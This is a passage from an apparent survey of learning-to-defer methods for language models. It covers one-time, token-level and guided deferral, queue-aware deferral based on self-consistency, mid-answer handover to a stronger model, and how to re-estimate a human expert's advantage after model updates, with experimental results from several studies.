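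In one-time deferral, the system picks a point in the answer, and the expert writes everything from there on. Let C_j be the total cost of handing over at point j, including errors and fees, and p_j the share that a network gives to that point. The loss is

−Σ_j (max_i C_i − C_j) · log p_j

This loss is Mozannar and Sontag's generalised cross-entropy, with hand-over points in place of labels. Handing over at the first point leaves the whole answer to the expert, and choosing the last point leaves it to the model. Rayan and Tewari prove that both losses are Bayes-consistent for a fixed model, the second provided that the hand-over points differ enough in cost. Allowing a hand-over at every position did not work best, probably because neighbouring points lead to almost the same result.

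The first test was writing one-sentence news summaries, where a small language model could defer to a larger one as the expert. The second was the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of 50 cities, with an optimisation program as the expert. Neither test involved people. The table shows how much each kind of deferral improved on deferring at random, averaged over different amounts of deferral.

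| What the system defers | Rule | News summaries | Tours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Best of those tested | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Everything after one point | Trained | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Everything after one point | Best confidence rule | −1.5% | −4.4% |
| Single tokens | Trained | 7.6% | – |
| Single tokens | Best confidence rule | 5.5% | – |
| – | Best possible | 15.5% | 100% |

On the summaries, no method of choosing whole answers did noticeably better than chance, not even a scorer trained to predict whether the expert would do better. The result for one-time deferral on these summaries is uncertain because it varied by about four points between runs. Token-level deferral clearly helped, and most of its benefit came from dividing the work more finely, since a simple confidence rule achieved over two thirds of it.

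Rayan and Tewari graded summaries by the words they share with a reference summary. If the reference is "Pregnant women can take this drug", the sentence "It is safe during pregnancy" shares no words with it, while "Pregnant women cannot take this drug" shares five of its six words and is dangerously wrong. The larger model had trained on summaries from the same source, so its wording probably resembled the references. A person who wrote an equally good summary in their own words would score lower, and a system trained on these scores would defer to people too rarely.

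Token-level deferral would also be impractical with a person, who would have to reread the unfinished text before supplying each word. One-time deferral is more realistic, because a doctor could finish a letter that the model had begun. But this design does not let the doctor correct what the model has already written, and few doctors would sign a letter they could not correct.

### Guided deferral

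A system can also hand over the model's reasoning with the case. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, call this guided deferral. Their language model reads a written report of a spinal MRI scan and judges whether a certain kind of narrowing is present at a given level of the spine. It writes its best reason for and against, followed by a probability. The system defers the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5, so its choice doesn't depend on which cases people tend to get wrong.

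The probabilities the model wrote in its text were badly calibrated, with an error of 0.27. A small classifier that used the model's internal state had an error of 0.01. About 95% of the cases were negative, which makes a low error easier to achieve. But the classifier was still far better on a measure that gave more weight to the rarer probabilities (0.08 versus 0.23). Asking a language model how sure it is may therefore be a poor way to estimate its quality.

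The experts in their pilot study were 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in the spine. Each judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 cases. If a participant disagreed with the model, they saw its reasoning and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than the model did alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

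This is encouraging, but we can't tell from the study how much the reasoning itself helped. Participants saw the reasoning only when they disagreed with the model, so they also learned that the model had given the other answer. No group learned this without seeing the reasoning. When a participant and the model made the same mistake, the participant moved on without reviewing the answer. In earlier experiments on deferral, showing people a model's prediction sometimes made them less accurate, so a hospital would need to test guidance on its own doctors. Although the model wrote text, the participants gave only yes-or-no answers.

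### A busy expert and a model of unknown reliability

*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, from October 2026, studies deferral when the language model's reliability is unknown to the system and the expert has a queue. The expert is simulated and always right.

The system measures confidence by self-consistency. The model answers each question 20 times, and the confidence score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The system then has to learn how often the model is right at each score, using only the deferred questions as their labels come back from the queue.

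The best rule compares the expected penalty for a wrong answer with the total penalty for deferring, which rises with the length of the queue, as it did for the content moderator. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions. With these penalties, the system should never defer a question that the model is more than about 69% likely to answer correctly.

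The learning rule treats the model's accuracy at each score as zero until reviews arrive, then uses a low estimate that is still consistent with them. Over 100,000 questions, ten reviews that all find the model correct raise this estimate only to 0.25. The system needs 39 such reviews in a row before it is guaranteed to accept answers with that score even when the queue is empty.

This caution guards against the problem described earlier, in which a system that stops deferring also stops learning. An estimate that is too low does less harm because it leads to more deferrals, which provide the labels needed to correct it.

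The table shows regret over 100,000 questions. Regret is the extra loss compared with a rule based on the model's true accuracy at every score, and a regret of 100 equals the loss from 100 wrong answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, NuminaMath contains harder ones, and MedMCQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

| Language model | Questions | Cautious rule | Less cautious variant | Plain averages | Score taken as accuracy |
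|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| Qwen3-4B | NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Qwen3-4B | MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

Using plain averages always did much worse than the cautious rule, because some runs stopped deferring too early. Treating the score itself as the model's accuracy worked fairly well in mathematics, where it twice beat the cautious rule. But it failed on the medical questions, because a model that has learned something false will repeat it consistently. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

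If a fallible human replaced the simulated expert, the labels would contain mistakes. Suppose the model is right on 90% of questions at some score and the human on 75%, and that they rarely make the same mistake. The two then agree on about 68% of questions. A system that treats the human's answers as the truth would estimate the model's accuracy at 68%, which is low enough that it may keep deferring to the human even though the model is more accurate.

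Self-consistency also depends on recognising when two answers are the same. This is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter. For longer texts, a system would have to group the answers by meaning, and 20 essays might all differ in ways that matter.

### Handing over before the answer is finished

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, has a language model estimate its chance of success while it writes. If the estimate falls too low, a stronger model takes over, so the expert is again not a person. The estimate comes from signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Let B be the estimated chance of success, q the stronger model's accuracy, γ the cost of handing over and L the cost of a wrong answer. By the end of the answer, a handover is worthwhile when

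B < q − γ/L

Earlier on, the threshold also has to allow for the cost of finishing the answer and the value of waiting for more evidence.

In a test on 257 programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. Handing a task to the larger model as soon as the estimate fell below a fixed threshold raised accuracy to about 75%. This used 30% fewer generated tokens than letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over the task.

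The threshold formula would apply to a person if the person's accuracy on the question replaced q. Shaikh also proves that, with the right threshold for choosing between handing over and finishing, errors in B add at most L times their average size to the cost. A person's accuracy is also uncertain, so the same argument adds L times the average error in its estimate to this bound. Good calibration is therefore at least as important with people, and both B and the estimate of the person's accuracy need it.

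Failures would probably overlap with human experts too, since people tend to struggle with some of the cases that are hard for models. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed (56%), although it solved 96% of the tasks that the small one got right. A system that used 81% as the larger model's accuracy on every task would greatly overestimate its accuracy on the tasks it was likely to receive.

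Saving tokens would matter much less when deferring to a person. Stopping a model halfway through an answer saves a few seconds of computation, but a person may need minutes or hours to write a new one. The person would also have to read the abandoned draft or start without it.

### Have people written the deferred answers?

Few if any studies from 2025 or 2026 have had people write answers to the questions that a deferral rule deferred to them. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare human and machine work without using one.

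*GDPval* is the largest of these. On its 220 public tasks, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time professionals could save by trying a model first and doing the task themselves if the result was unsatisfactory. If a review takes one hour and the professional redoes the other 52.4% of tasks at seven hours each, the average is 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours per task instead of seven. The professional acts as the rejector here, so every task takes some of their time, and the saving depends on their noticing poor work. A rule that deferred without a review would avoid the extra hour but sometimes let poor work through.

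The human's advantage varies widely between tasks. Participants in the study of data management plans generally rated the human-written plans between those of the two language models, so deferring to a person would have helped with only one of the models. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), two people with experience in machine learning research were much better than language models at finding gaps in 100 research plans. Neither study had enough people to estimate how quality varies between prompts, which a deferral rule needs.

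*GDPval* may also understate how much people contribute, because its instructions contained everything needed for the task. In ordinary work, people often have to find out what the client wants, and the models did worse when the instructions left out context.

### When the model improves

Any estimate of the human's advantage applies to one version of the model. If an update raises the hospital model's quality on questions about medicines from 0.75 to 0.85, the doctor's advantage falls from 0.15 to 0.05, which is less than the fee. A system that keeps using the old estimate loses 0.05 on each of these questions it defers.

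Such updates are frequent. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) reports on a test based on the *GDPval* tasks, in which the new model's work was expected to beat its predecessor Sonnet 4.5's over 85% of the time. The top six entries on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* all date from September to November 2026. These tests compare models with each other, so they do not measure the current gap between models and people, but they show that the 2025 figure of 47.6% is badly out of date.

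After each model update, the hospital can reuse the doctors' old replies as long as the questions and the doctors stay much the same. It only needs to generate new model answers and grade them against the stored replies. In the earlier calculation with 500 tasks, this would take over 500 hours of grading but avoid another 3,500 hours of writing. An update can improve some kinds of answer and make others worse, so the hospital should grade each kind separately rather than lower the old advantage by the same amount for all of them.

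A system that learns from reviews while in use has to discard some of its old reviews. Suppose it has reviews of 200 answers from the old model, 60% of them correct, and 50 from the new model, 90% of them correct. The combined average is 66%, so in the congested-queue example the system could keep deferring questions that the new model answers well. A decline is harder to notice at scores where the system no longer defers. But unlike a tired radiologist, a model changes on a known date, so the operator can reset the estimates that day and go back to deferring cautiously.
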